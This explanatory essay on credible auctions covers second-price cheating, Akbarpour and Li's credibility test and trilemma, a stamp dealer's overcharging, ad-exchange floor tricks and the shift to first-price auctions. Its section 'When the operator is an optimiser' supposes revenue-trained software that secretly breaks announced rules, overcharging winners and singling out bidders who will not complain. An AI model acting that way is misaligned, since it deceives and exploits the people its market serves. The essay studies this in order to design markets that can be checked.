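# Keeping AI-run markets and mediators honest when the operator has its own objective

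## What a market operator promises and how it can break the promise

In an auction, the operator collects bids from would-be buyers and applies rules that decide who gets the object and at what price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), a popular account of that year's economics prize, lists electricity, government bonds, radio frequencies and emission allowances among the things sold this way. Search rankings and mediated negotiations have the same structure. Participants send messages, such as bids, product listings or confidential statements of what they would settle for, and an operator turns those messages into an outcome.

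A market's operator may be a person, a firm or an AI system. Economists use the term "mechanism" for the rules that turn participants' messages into an outcome and payments. The announced rules are the mechanism the operator has told participants it will run, and a deviation is anything the operator does that departs from them. The operator has room to deviate because it knows everyone's bids, while a bidder knows only her own bid and what she has to pay.

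### One stamp, three bidders

Suppose a rare stamp is worth 100 dollars to one collector, 60 to another and 20 to a third. In a first-price auction, each submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A collector who bids the stamp's full value to him gains nothing by winning, so sensible bidders bid less. How much less depends on what they expect the others to bid. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) solves a simple case in which each of N bidders draws a value at random, with all values between zero and some maximum equally likely. In equilibrium, each bids (N − 1)/N of their value. With three bidders that is two thirds, so the collectors would bid about 67, 40 and 13 dollars.

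A second-price auction also takes sealed bids and gives the stamp to the highest bidder, but the winner pays the next-highest bid. With bids of 100, 60 and 20, the price is 60. In an ascending auction, the familiar kind with a rising price, one collector drops out at 20 and another at 60, and the last one left buys the stamp for 60 or slightly more.

Vickrey argued for the second-price rule on the grounds that a bidder's own bid decides whether he wins but not what he pays if he does. If the collector who values the stamp at 100 bids 70 instead, he still wins and still pays 60. If he bids 50, he loses to the bid of 60 and forgoes a gain of 40. If the collector who values it at 60 bids 110, he wins but pays 100, which leaves him 40 worse off. Rules are strategy-proof when telling the truth is a participant's best choice whatever the others do. Vickrey counted the effort this saves among the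 main advantages of such rules, since bidders only have to work out what the object is worth to them and don't need to guess what their rivals will do.

Every step of that argument relies on the price coming from someone else's bid. If the operator quietly charges the winner $1 less than his own bid, a bidder who values the item at $100 gains $1 by bidding truthfully, but would have gained $31 by bidding $70. Bidders now do better by bidding below their true value, so truthful bidding is good advice only for those who can count on the operator to apply the second-price rule.

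Most real auctions add a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. With a reserve of 75, the winner in the second-price auction pays 75 instead of 60. With a reserve of 110, the stamp stays unsold. Setting the reserve before seeing the bids is therefore a gamble. A seller who sees the bids first can set it at 99 and be sure to receive 99.

The example also assumes private values, meaning that what the stamp is worth to one collector does not depend on what the others think of it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) calls the strict form of this assumption useful for analysis but rare in practice, and plainly wrong for anything with an important resale value. Diamond dealers bidding for a raw stone are all estimating the same resale price, and the winner tends to be the dealer who overestimated it most. In such a market, a rival's bid also gives information about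 what the object is worth, so a bid made up by the operator misleads the other bidders as well as pushing up the price.

### What follows if nothing binds the operator

Auction theory has mostly taken the operator's good conduct for granted. Akbarpour and Li (2018), in *Credible Mechanisms*, quote the standard statement of this assumption from a 1987 survey by McAfee and McMillan. Under it, the auctioneer binds himself so that "he cannot change his procedures after observing the bids", even if he would profit from doing so, and all the bidders know this. Theorists then focus on giving bidders a reason to be honest and leave out the operator's own incentives.

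Put them back, and the second-price auction has an obvious hole. The operator opens the bids of 100, 60 and 20, tells the winner that the next bid was 99, and collects 99. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, use the same figures to show why the winner cannot object. A charge of 99 has an innocent explanation, because some other bidder might really have bid 99. The collector who bid 60 learns only that he lost, which is true. The two could expose the overcharge by comparing notes, but they may never have heard of each other. (From this idea Akbarpour and Li built a formal test of whether an operator would gain by cheating.)

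The trick does not carry over to the other two formats. In a first-price auction the winner knows what he bid, so an operator that demanded more would, according to Akbarpour and Li, be sued and lose. In an ascending auction the operator never learns that the winner would have paid up to 100, so bids from an invented rival may drive him off and leave the stamp unsold.

Vickrey himself conceded that the second-price method might not be "automatically self-policing" to the same degree as the first-price one, though he expected no real difficulty. He proposed showing the winner the second-best bid and having all bids go first to a trustworthy holder, who would certify them and pass them to the seller together. This would prevent shill bidding, in which the seller, or someone acting for the seller, enters a fake bid just below the top one to raise the price. He worried more that the seller's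 agent and the top bidder would defraud the seller. They could show the top bid to the runner-up and pay him to keep quiet, so that the third-highest bid sets the price. In the stamp example, the winner would then pay 20 instead of 60.

### A stamp auctioneer in Connecticut

Stamp dealers had been running second-price auctions by post for decades before Vickrey described them. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces the practice back to 1893 and includes testimony from people in the trade. One of them, Jeff Purser, ran stamp auctions in Connecticut in the 1980s. He promised in his terms of sale to reduce every mail bid to "one advance over the next highest bid", an advance being the minimum step between bids, and at first he kept that promise.

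Then an elderly customer who trusted the firm mailed in some high bids for a sale. Purser charged him his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was far lower. Purser's wife, who ran the business with him, found the invoice and confronted him. He answered that a bank loan was due the next day. She agreed to go along if the next catalogue said that lots sell at one advance over the second-highest bid "unless we need the money". Purser recalculated all the invoices for the sale and decided to leave the auction business.

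The customer had not complained, and his invoice gave him no reason to. A second person inside the firm, who knew the rule and could see all the bids, exposed the deviation.

Purser gave his account by e-mail years later, and one man's account can't show how common the practice was. But it fits what bidders feared. Herbert Trenchard, a veteran collector whom Lucking-Reiley also consulted, sent mail bids only to firms he trusted, and kept even those bids conservative.

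*Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, 1990) offered two main explanations for why hardly anyone seemed to use the second-price auction, even though it looked excellent on paper. One was bidders' fear that the auctioneer would cheat. The other, which the paper gave more weight, was their reluctance to reveal their true values, since people they must later do business with may learn the figure and use it against them. Lucking-Reiley's research later showed that the format was less rare than the paper suggested, with at least several hundred stamp firms using it before 1961. According to Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize*, the pure form has still not spread much beyond stamps, but eBay's automatic bidding, which raises a buyer's offer just enough to beat the competition, is a widely used relative.

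*Credibility in second-price auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment that put ordinary people in Purser's position. Each group had two buyers and one seller. The experimenters gave each buyer a random value between 0 and 100 and announced the second-price rule. In one version, the seller saw both bids and could charge the winner anything up to the winner's own bid. Groups were anonymous and changed every round, so sellers could not build a reputation. The sellers charged the honest price in only 20% of 480 auctions. Of the 48 sellers, 3 never overcharged and 23 always did. On average, sellers took about 60% of the gap between the two bids.

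Buyers adjusted by bidding about 83% of their value, compared with 101% when a computer applied the second-price rule faithfully and 74% in a first-price auction. Dianat and Freer then removed the announced rule from the instructions and left the sellers' powers unchanged. Sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers bid almost exactly as they had under first-price rules. So announcing the rule had partly restrained sellers, even without enforcement, though the participants were students in a toy market with small sums at stake.

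### Three kinds of operator

How much an operator gains from a deviation depends on how it earns its money.

Many operators work on commission. Lucking-Reiley put the traditional auctioneer's commission at around 25% of the sale price, counting fees from both sides. On the stamp, reporting a false price of 99 dollars instead of the honest 60 would raise the commission from 15 dollars to 24.75. At the 5% or less that he reported for Internet auction sites, the same lie would add under 2 dollars, and a site with hundreds of thousands of customers has more reputation to lose. A low commission weakens the temptation only if the operator takes nothing else. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman on a 10% commission who passes a seller's asking price to a buyer. If the seller asks 100 dollars and the middleman quotes 120, a buyer who accepts gives him 20 dollars on top of his commission of 10, and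 neither side sees anything odd.

Other operators trade in the market they run. An auctioneer who owns the stamp keeps all 39 dollars of the overcharge. He can also profit without changing the price. Trenchard warned that a very high mail bid may prompt the auctioneer to look again at the lot, discover what the bidder had noticed, and withdraw it. A modern version occurs on blockchains, where a firm called a block builder assembles pending transactions into the next block of the ledger. Traders bid to have the builder include transactions that exploit brief profit opportunities, and to bid they must show the builder the transaction. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) models a builder that can look at the winning transaction, replace it with one of its own and keep part of the profit. In the model, traders respond by choosing between a risky ordinary bid and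 a bid high enough to make the theft not worthwhile for the builder. The paper concludes that the auction format alone does not determine whether such a market is trustworthy, because that also depends on how easily the builder can copy the opportunity.

The third kind of operator trains software towards a target such as revenue and lets it make the decisions. This kind overlaps with the other two, because the firm behind the software may earn commission or trade for itself. But here no person chooses each price, and perhaps no person wrote the pricing rule. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), which argues for markets with learned components, acknowledges that people can understand, audit and anticipate fixed rules, while a learned policy may be opaque, unstable or open to exploitation through its updates.

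### When the operator is an optimiser

Purser knowingly broke his promise, but software can end up doing the same thing without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a platform lets a program see the bids and then set the reserve price for each sale, and rewards it for revenue. If the bids are 100 and 60, a reserve of 50 brings in 60, a reserve of 80 brings in 80, and a reserve of 99 brings in 99. Training reinforces whatever earned more, so over many sales the program drifts towards reserves just below the top bid, which overcharges winners as Purser did. The engineers asked for better reserve prices, and the breach came from letting the program see the bids before it set the reserve, a design choice that may have looked harmless.

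The result is hard for a buyer to recognise. In *The Dark Arts Of Second-Price Auctions*, a column about ad exchanges, advertising-technology employee Reinhold complained that a buyer who bids 5 dollars when the next bid is 3 may be charged anything in between, and cannot tell whether a price floor or a rival's bid set the price.

An optimiser can also break its promise in a different way for each participant. Purser overcharged one trusting customer, but a program with a record of everyone's past bids could estimate the most each participant will pay, and learn not to overcharge those who complain or compare prices. Even a first-price auction protects bidders less than it seems to. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers platforms that gather information through surveys and informal questions, and whose algorithm may change between the answer and the sale. If three bidders each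 bid two thirds of their value, the platform can multiply a bid of 67 by one and a half and conclude that the stamp is worth about 100 to that bidder. It can then ask him for just under 100, either later or through another company, and he accepts because the stamp is still worth more to him than the new price.

Sornwanee also works out what happens if buyers foresee this. With a single buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, the equilibrium price is always 50, whatever the buyer tells the platform. If some answer led to a lower price, every buyer would give it, and the platform would learn nothing from it. A platform that cannot bind itself therefore can't benefit from the information it collects, so even a selfish operator has a reason to want binding rules.

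How readily trained systems find such departures in practice is an empirical question. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) cites studies in which autonomous pricing systems behaved strategically in repeated markets, but those systems took part in the markets and did not run them. In Dianat and Freer's laboratory experiment, human sellers held back partly because they disliked breaking an announced rule, but a program rewarded only for revenue lacks this aversion unless someone builds it in.

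### Writing the promise down

An operator's conduct counts as a deviation only if it breaks a rule. Akbarpour and Li cite a newspaper report from 2000 that New York City's regulations let auctioneers invent bids up to an item's secret reserve price. Such a bid therefore didn't break the city's rules, even if it surprised the bidders. Anyone who designs, joins or judges a market should start by writing the operator's promise as a rule precise enough that they can tell whether the operator has broken it.

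Old stamp catalogues show the difference between a vague promise and a precise one. Some told bidders that the firm would buy for them "at the lowest price possible", a promise that almost any invoice could satisfy. William P. Brown's New York catalogue of 1897 instead gave a worked example in which the firm's own offer was $1.50, the bids were $1.60, $2 and $10, and the $10 bidder got the lot for $2.10. Anyone who knows those bids can calculate that charging the winner $9 would break the promise.

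Four things need to be in the rule:

- The inputs. For the stamp: one sealed bid from each registered bidder, received by noon on Friday, and a reserve price that the seller fixes before the first bid arrives. No record of past bids, and no bids from the operator or its affiliates.
- The outcome. The highest bid at or above the reserve wins, and the earlier of two equal bids takes precedence. If no bid reaches the reserve, the seller keeps the stamp.
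- The price. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is greater, and any fee appears on a separate line.
- Who may see what, and when. Nobody opens a bid before noon on Friday. Afterwards the winner may see the second-highest bid, and the operator may not use the bids for any other purpose.

For a ranking, the operator should specify the same four items, but replace the price with whatever sellers pay for their position and state whether its own ownership of a product is an input. The last item matters most in a negotiation, because a mediator who passes one side's confidential limit to the other has broken the promise even if the settlement looks reasonable. If an operator won't commit to one of the four items in writing, participants should assume it will decide that item after reading their messages.

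## Checking whether the operator would gain by cheating

If a rule is precise, someone who knows all the bids can tell when the operator breaks it. A bidder knows only his own bid, so he also needs to know whether the operator could break the rule without any bidder noticing, and whether it would gain by doing so. Akbarpour and Li turned this into a test that anyone can do on paper before the market opens, using the announced rules, a list of what each participant sees, and an assumption about what the operator wants.

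### Running the test on the stamp auction

In Akbarpour and Li's model, the operator deals with every bidder separately, as if by telephone. Each bidder observes the messages between himself and the operator, whether he got the object, and what he paid. The model assumes he observes the last two correctly, which rules out an operator that steals from bidders or sells counterfeit copies to several winners.

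The next step is to list the operator's safe deviations, meaning conduct that always leaves every bidder an innocent explanation. An innocent explanation is a set of bids by the others that would have produced, under the announced rules, exactly what this bidder saw. In a second-price auction with bids of $100, $60 and $20 and no reserve, the operator can sell to the top bidder at any price up to $100, because a rival might have bid that much. It can sell to the second-highest bidder at up to $60 and let the top bidder believe that someone outbid him. It can also tell all three that they lost. It can't charge the winner $101 or charge a loser anything, because the rules would never lead to that. The explanations don't have to agree with each other, because the bidders never compare them.

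The last step is to check whether any safe deviation on the list earns the operator more than following the rules. If none does, the mechanism is credible. The second-price auction fails this test because the best deviation brings in 100 dollars and the honest price is 60. In a first-price auction with bids of 67, 40 and 13 dollars, the operator can sell to any of the three collectors, but only at that collector's own bid. The most it can get is 67 dollars, which is also what the rules prescribe, so it gains nothing by deviating.

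The list has to cover how the operator communicates as well as the result it announces. Akbarpour and Li construct a game with three participants in which the operator can safely reach its favourite outcome only by contacting the third before the second, because the second participant knows, once contacted, that this outcome should not occur. An operator that changed the result after receiving all the messages would get caught.

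### The definition in symbols

Write θ for the full list of the bidders' values, θᵢ for bidder i's own value, and θ₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Let R be the operator's conduct under the announced rules and D any other conduct. The bidders act throughout as they would if they believed the rules, and oᵢ(D, θ) is everything bidder i then observes. In this slightly simplified notation, D is a safe deviation if

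for every i and every θ there is some θ̂₋ᵢ such that oᵢ(D, θ) = oᵢ(R, (θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ)).

The values with a hat are the innocent explanation: other people's values, possibly fictitious, that would make honest conduct look the same to bidder i. Now let u₀(D, θ) be the operator's payoff and E the average over all possible values, weighted by how likely they are. The mechanism is credible if

E[u₀(R, θ)] ≥ E[u₀(D, θ)] for every safe deviation D.

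The test covers only safe tricks, meaning those that can never expose the operator. It leaves out a trick that would expose the operator in even one case out of a thousand, so an operator willing to run small risks can still cheat in a credible auction. Something outside the auction, such as a court, has to deter such cheating.

Averaging requires knowing how likely the different values are. For cases where nobody knows this, Akbarpour and Li offer a version of the check that needs no probabilities. It tests whether the operator has a safe deviation that never earns less than honesty and sometimes earns more, such as overcharging in a second-price auction.

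### Two bidders with values between 0 and 1

For example, an auction might have no reserve price and two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the higher value is 2/3 and the lower is 1/3. In an honest second-price auction, both bid their values and the winner pays the lower bid, so the operator earns 1/3 on average. If the operator instead charges the winner the higher bid while both keep bidding truthfully, it earns 2/3 on average.

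Suppose the bidders realize what the operator is doing. If one bidder bids half his value, a rival's bid of b (up to 1/2) wins with probability 2b. A rival with value v then expects to gain 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2, so he also does best by bidding half his value. When both do this, the winner pays half of the higher value, and the operator's expected revenue returns to 1/3.

Partial cheating works out the same way. Let the operator add to the second-highest bid a share s of the gap between the two bids. Bidders who expect this bid v/(1 + s), and the average price is

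[s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/3] / (1 + s) = 1/3

whatever the share. The cheating pays only for as long as bidders underestimate it. *Header Bidding and Auctions with Intermediaries*, a Stanford thesis, reaches a related result for middlemen in advertising: if a middleman does not commit to a pricing rule, then under certain limits on what it can charge, bidders should bid as in a first-price auction.

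| Winner pays | Bidders bid | Operator's average revenue | Bidders' joint average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest bid | Full value | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Own bid | Full value | 2/3 | 0 |
| Own bid | Half of value | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second-highest bid | Half of value | 1/6 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the operator keeps its promise but can't convince bidders of it, so it earns 1/6, half of what a trusted operator earns. It could double its revenue by cheating as the bidders expect, or by openly announcing a first-price auction, which has the same effect without a lie. Bidders who foresee the cheating lose nothing on average in this symmetric case, but they can no longer simply bid what the object is worth to them, and those who misjudge how far to lower their bids end up worse off.

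Dianat and Freer tested this setting in the laboratory with values up to 100, so the predicted average revenue was 33 under every format. Sellers actually earned 36 when a computer applied the second-price rule, 50 in the first-price auction, and 53 when they were free to overcharge. Sellers who could overcharge took 60% of the gap, so by the formula above buyers should have bid about 63% of their value, but they bid 83%. Misplaced trust can't fully explain this overbidding, because buyers also overbid in the first-price auction, where they had nothing to misjudge about the seller. Still, in this experiment sellers lost no revenue to distrust, and buyers lost money because they lowered their bids too little.

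### Why an optimal auction can have only two of the three properties

In a static auction, each bidder sends a single message, such as a sealed bid, without first learning anything about the others. Akbarpour and Li's main result is a trilemma in which an optimal auction can have any two of the properties of being static, strategy-proof and credible, but not all three.

In this result, an auction is "optimal" if no other auction that bidders would join voluntarily earns more on average. The result assumes that only the winner pays and that each bidder's value is private and drawn independently from the same known distribution. That distribution must also meet a technical condition called regularity, which a uniform distribution does. Under these conditions, and with the right reserve price, each pair of properties leaves one familiar format. The second-price auction is static and strategy-proof,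 the first-price auction is static and credible, and the ascending auction, under some further technical conditions, is strategy-proof and credible.

In a credible static auction, each winning bid must correspond to exactly one price. Suppose instead that a bid of 70 sometimes wins at 50 and sometimes at 65, depending on the other bids. Whenever the price should be 50, the operator can charge 65, and the winner can't tell. With only one possible price for each winning bid, a bidder knows what he will pay if he wins, so he is in effect bidding that price. An optimal auction among symmetric bidders must also sell to the bidder with the highest value. The highest bidder therefore wins and pays his bid, as in a first-price auction. This auction can't be strategy-proof, because bidders gain by bidding below their value.

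In auctions with several rounds, a bidder must likewise already know his price at any moment when he might win without acting again. Otherwise, the operator could pick the highest of the possible prices. An ascending auction meets this requirement. A bidder who agrees to stay in at 60 pays 60 if his last rival then quits. His price still depends on how far the rival was willing to go, but he learns this from the rising price before he commits.

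The remaining way to cheat is to place fake bids, which could keep the price rising after the last rival has quit. In the earlier example of two bidders with values between 0 and 1, suppose one quits at a price of 0.6. The operator knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between 0.6 and 1. It can sell now for 0.6. If it pretends that the rival is still bidding and pushes the price to 0.7, the bidder stays in with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%, so the operator earns 0.525 on average. More generally, pushing the price from p to a higher price q earns q(1 − q)/(1 − p) on average. This falls as q rises above 1/2, so once the price is at least 1/2, the operator does best to stop and sell.

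Akbarpour and Li's general proof needs no such calculation. In an ascending auction, a bidder does best by staying in while the price is below his value and then quitting, and this remains true under any safe deviation. Suppose some safe deviation earned the operator more than following the rules. The operator could have announced that deviation as its rules from the start, and bidders would have behaved the same way. That auction would earn more than the optimal one, which is impossible. The proof holds even if bidders can't hear one another, as when the operator telephones each of them privately.

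Other strategy-proof formats fail because they let the operator learn too much. For example, when the price reaches 50, the operator might ask the two remaining bidders whether they would go to 90. If one says yes and the other no, the operator can safely charge the first up to 90 by exaggerating his rival's limit. In an ascending auction, everyone who might still win says only that he is still in, so the operator never learns how much more the eventual winner would have paid.

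Credibility alone doesn't determine the auction format. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone claims the object, is credible although it is neither static nor strategy-proof. In the *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020), Akbarpour and Li show that a credible, strategy-proof optimal auction also exists when the operator sells several identical items to bidders who each want one. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) points to designs that are static, strategy-proof and credible because they use cryptography to bind the operator.

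### Where the assumptions give way

The ascending auction is credible only with the right reserve price, which is 1/2 in the example. Suppose there is no reserve and the last rival quits at 0.3. Selling now brings in 0.3, but using fake bids to push the price to 0.5 brings in 0.5 with probability 5/7, or about 0.36 on average. An operator that does this every time raises its average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12. A seller who advertises too low a reserve therefore gives himself a reason to cheat. Bidders must also know the reserve in advance. If the seller keeps it secret and charges 99 dollars for the stamp, he can claim that the reserve was 99, and the bidders can't disprove it even if they all share what they saw. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) proves that, in its setting, no optimal static auction is credible when the seller also has private information about what the object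 is worth to him.

Symmetry between bidders matters too, and a platform with records of past bids may well lack it. Suppose the operator knows that one bidder is richer, with a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Its best price when facing him alone is 1. If the announced reserve is 1/2 for everyone, the operator can safely profit by placing fake bids between 1/2 and 1 against him. Akbarpour and Li show that an ascending auction can stay credible among unequal bidders if its rules openly treat them unequally, for instance by requiring one bidder to offer 100 dollars to beat another's 50. They also note that strong bidders can sometimes hide their identities and bid through proxies, which would restore the symmetry.

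Few important auctions charge losers, but without the condition that only winners pay, the operator may gain by cheating. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays his bid and the highest bidder gets the object. If handing over the object costs the operator anything, it can collect all the payments, tell each bidder that he lost, and keep the object.

Bidders can limit how the operator can cheat by sharing what they saw. Akbarpour and Li extend the test to groups, so that one explanation must fit everything a group's members observed. Sharing never makes cheating easier, but in a second-price auction it removes the profit from cheating only if every bidder takes part. If the collectors who bid 100 and 20 compare notes and the third stays silent, the operator can claim that the silent one bid 99. Publishing the sale price doesn't prevent this, because each loser can believe that another loser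 set it. Operators also have legitimate reasons to keep bids secret. Mobile companies don't want rivals to learn what a band of spectrum is worth to them, and recent spectrum auctions in Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria and Switzerland kept the losing bids confidential even after the auctions ended.

The analysis so far assumes a single sale. An operator that sells repeatedly has a reputation to protect, but how much that restrains it depends on how much it cares about future sales and how likely bidders are to discover cheating. By definition, a bidder can't detect a safe deviation on the spot. Akbarpour and Li think that advertisers, who take part in a huge number of auctions, might detect cheating statistically. Bidders for spectrum or a state-owned company don't have a long record of auctions to examine.

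### An operator that favours its own affiliate

The payoff u₀ can include things other than revenue. Akbarpour and Li note that their results need only small changes if the operator cares about a weighted average of its revenue and the total benefit to everyone. u₀ should also include any dislike of breaking rules, which some sellers had in Dianat and Freer's experiment. There, each additional 10 points between the two bids raised the chance of overcharging by about 4 percentage points, as one would expect if sellers disliked breaking their promise and did so only for a large enough gain.

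A stake in one of the bidders changes the test much more. Suppose an affiliate of the operator competes with an outsider, and the operator's payoff is the price it receives plus a bonus k if the affiliate wins. The bonus might be the profit the parent company makes when its subsidiary gets the business. Let k be 0.10, and let the outsider bid 0.40 and the affiliate 0.35 in a first-price auction. The operator earns 0.40 if it follows the rules and 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 if it gives the object to the affiliate. The outsider sees only that he lost, so he can't tell whether the operator cheated or the affiliate bid more. The first-price auction, which is credible when the operator wants only revenue, therefore fails whenever the affiliate's bid is less than 0.10 below the outsider's.

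The ascending auction does even worse. Say the affiliate is willing to pay up to 0.60 and the outsider up to 0.90. Under the rules, the outsider wins at about 0.60. The operator can instead keep raising the price in the affiliate's name until the outsider quits, then sell to the affiliate at 0.60. It gives up almost no revenue and collects the bonus, so any bonus above zero makes cheating worthwhile.

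The operator doesn't need an innocent explanation for an affiliate that is in on the scheme, so more deviations are safe. For example, the operator can show the affiliate an outsider's sealed bid and let it offer slightly more. Google's "Last Look" policy gave its own ad exchange a similar advantage. According to Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025), the exchange could adjust bids after seeing the best bid from a rival exchange in an otherwise sealed auction.

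The adapted test includes the operator's whole payoff in u₀, counting what its affiliates earn, and removes those affiliates from the list of bidders it has to deceive. For trained software, the best first guess at u₀ is the target that its training rewarded. The next step is to identify what extra information would expose the deviation. One option is to tell losers the lowest bid that would have won. *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* (Bigler, 2019) promised buyers that figure. If an outsider bid 0.40 and lost, then read that 0.36 would have been enough, it would know that something was wrong. But the operator supplies the figure and can misreport it as easily as it can misreport a rival's bid.

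### Why advertising exchanges moved to first-price auctions

Websites sell much of their advertising space through ad exchanges, where advertisers bid to show one ad to one visitor. Each sale takes milliseconds, which is too short for an ascending auction. By the trilemma, an exchange that wants an optimal auction must therefore give up either strategy-proofness or credibility. For years the exchanges ran second-price auctions. AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX began moving to first-price auctions in 2017 and finished in 2018, according to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026). Google switched its exchange in October 2019, and the last few percent of traffic followed by mid-December, according to its release notes (Google, 2019).

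This looks like a clear case of bidders losing trust and exchanges turning to the credible format. Bidders did have reason for distrust. Digiday's *How SSPs use deceptive price floors to squeeze ad buyers*, published in September 2017, described exchanges that set the reserve price after the bids arrived. If a website gave them half a second to respond, their code collected bids for 0.49 seconds and then set the floor at 95% of the highest one. An advertiser who bid 50 dollars would pay 47.50 and could assume an ordinary floor had set the price. He would have had to compare records with the website to find out. The 95% figure came from a study by an unnamed buying platform and OpenX, an exchange with a commercial interest in exposing its rivals.

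Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi (2019), in *First-price Auctions in Online Display Advertising*, reject this explanation, which they call the main one in the literature so far, citing Akbarpour and Li as an example. They argue that advertisers had distrusted exchanges for years without any move to first price, and that the move followed a change in how websites collected bids. Websites used to try exchanges one after another and accept the first adequate offer. From about 2014 they adopted header bidding, asking all exchanges at once and taking the highest offer. By the end of 2016 more than 70% of top publishers used it, by some estimates, and exchanges started experimenting with first-price auctions a few months later.

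An example shows why header bidding would have this effect. One exchange has bids of $10 and $4, and another has bids of $7 and $6. If both run second-price auctions, the first passes on an offer of $4 and the second an offer of $6. The first exchange loses the sale despite having the highest bidder, but it would win if it passed on its top bid instead. In Despotakis and colleagues' model, which has one website, two exchanges and four advertisers, the auction format makes no difference to the exchanges' revenue under the old system. Under header bidding, both exchanges run first-price auctions in the only equilibrium.

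Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng (2020), two of whom worked at Google, get the same result without header bidding in *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* They assume that advertisers use one bidding strategy for all exchanges, as many smaller ones do. Suppose two equally large exchanges serve the two bidders from the earlier example, and one exchange switches to first price. Bidders respond by bidding two thirds of their value on both exchanges. The exchange that switched now earns 4/9 per auction, while the other's revenue drops from 1/3 to 2/9. Each exchange earns more by switching, whatever the other does, but once both have switched, each earns 1/3 again. Paes Leme and colleagues mention credibility only as a further argument for first price.

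Google's internal documents also point towards competition. *Bidding Strategies & Auction Mechanisms* (2014), a February slide deck that became a trial exhibit, listed both transparency and a level playing field with other exchanges among the reasons for first price. In *Display RevForce* (2017), a July e-mail thread, managers worried about losing market share because websites set higher floors for Google's exchange than for others. Some proposed first price as a remedy, but another manager called it a very long-term solution, if one at all. In public, Cox (2019) said in *Simplifying programmatic* that the change would reduce complexity and create a fair and transparent market, and that auctions on Google Search and YouTube would stay as they were. Despotakis and colleagues consider this their clearest evidence, because Google kept the second-price format for the space it sold itself, where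 advertisers had to trust it just as much and no other exchange stood between them.

Header bidding explains the timing better than distrust does, but the two explanations are harder to separate than the dates suggest. A buying-platform executive told Digiday that header bidding brought the floor tricks "into full force". An exchange that secretly raises its floor passes a higher price to the website and wins more often, so the same competition that favoured first price also made cheating more profitable. Despotakis and colleagues themselves say that exchanges first tried in-between formats with undisclosed floors, and that plain first price quickly replaced these because they lacked transparency. Competition can therefore account for exchanges charging winners their full bids, while lack of trust helps to explain why they ended up saying so openly.

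In the two-bidder example, charging full bids was profitable until bidders adjusted. Google's 2014 deck simulated the change of format using auction logs, and the results showed the same pattern. Simulated revenue rose by 114% if no buyer reacted. It rose by 30% if Google's own buying network cut its bids to 60% of their former level and outside buyers cut theirs to 70%, but fell by 3% if outside buyers cut theirs to 40%.

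*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) compared groups of websites on the AppNexus exchange that switched auction format between 2017 and 2020 with websites that had not. Prices jumped by 25% to 70% on the websites that switched. After the later switches, the increase tended to fade within one to two months, although some of these estimates are noisy and the jump in the last switch was not statistically significant. In three of the four switches, advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding software saw smaller increases, probably because the software lowered their bids sooner.

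## Choosing a format when the operator has secrets or fake bidders

Under the trilemma, an operator that must finish the sale in one round should use a first-price auction, and one that has more time and wants truthful bids should use an ascending auction. Both recommendations assume that bidders know what the object is worth to the seller, that every bidder is real, and that nobody minds how much the operator learns. When one of these assumptions fails, the best format can change, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

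### A seller whose cost nobody knows

A house owner may have a private reason to turn down a low offer, and a freight broker may know the lowest price she would accept. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang call this private minimum the seller's cost. As in Akbarpour and Li's model, the seller speaks to each bidder separately. A seller with a higher cost should set a higher reserve price, so a bidder who hears a high reserve can't tell whether it reflects the seller's true cost.

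Their example, put in dollars, has two bidders who each value the object at $1,000 or $2,000, with equal probability, and a seller whose cost is $0 or $700. In the optimal first-price auction, a seller with no cost quotes a reserve of $1,000 and accepts bids of $1,000 or $1,667. Bidders with the higher value choose the higher bid. A seller with a cost of $700 quotes a reserve of $2,000 and accepts only bids of $2,000.

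Suppose the seller has no cost, quotes bidder 1 the honest reserve and receives his bid of $1,667. If she follows the rules, she earns $1,667 whatever bidder 2 does. If she tells bidder 2 that the reserve is $2,000, he pays it half the time, and otherwise she accepts bidder 1's offer, so she earns about $1,833 on average. Bidder 2 hears what an honest seller with a cost of $700 would say, and bidder 1 sees nothing unusual, so the deviation is safe.

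When costs and values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the seller can use bidder 1's bid as bidder 2's reserve. With uniform values, the best reserve is halfway between the seller's cost and 1, so a seller with no cost should quote 0.5. If bidder 1 values the object at 0.9, he then bids about 0.59. The seller quotes bidder 2 a reserve of 0.59, as if her cost were about 0.18. If bidder 2 values the object at less than 0.59, he declines and the seller takes bidder 1's bid. If bidder 2 values it at 0.8, he bids 0.62 instead of the 0.56 he would have bid under a reserve of 0.5.

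If nobody has bid by the time the seller reaches the last bidder, she can gain by lowering the reserve slightly for him alone. He thinks he still has rivals, so he bids more than he would if he knew he was the only one left. One of the two tricks is available in practically every sale. Bidders who expect these tricks bid less from the start, so the seller loses because she can't commit to not using them.

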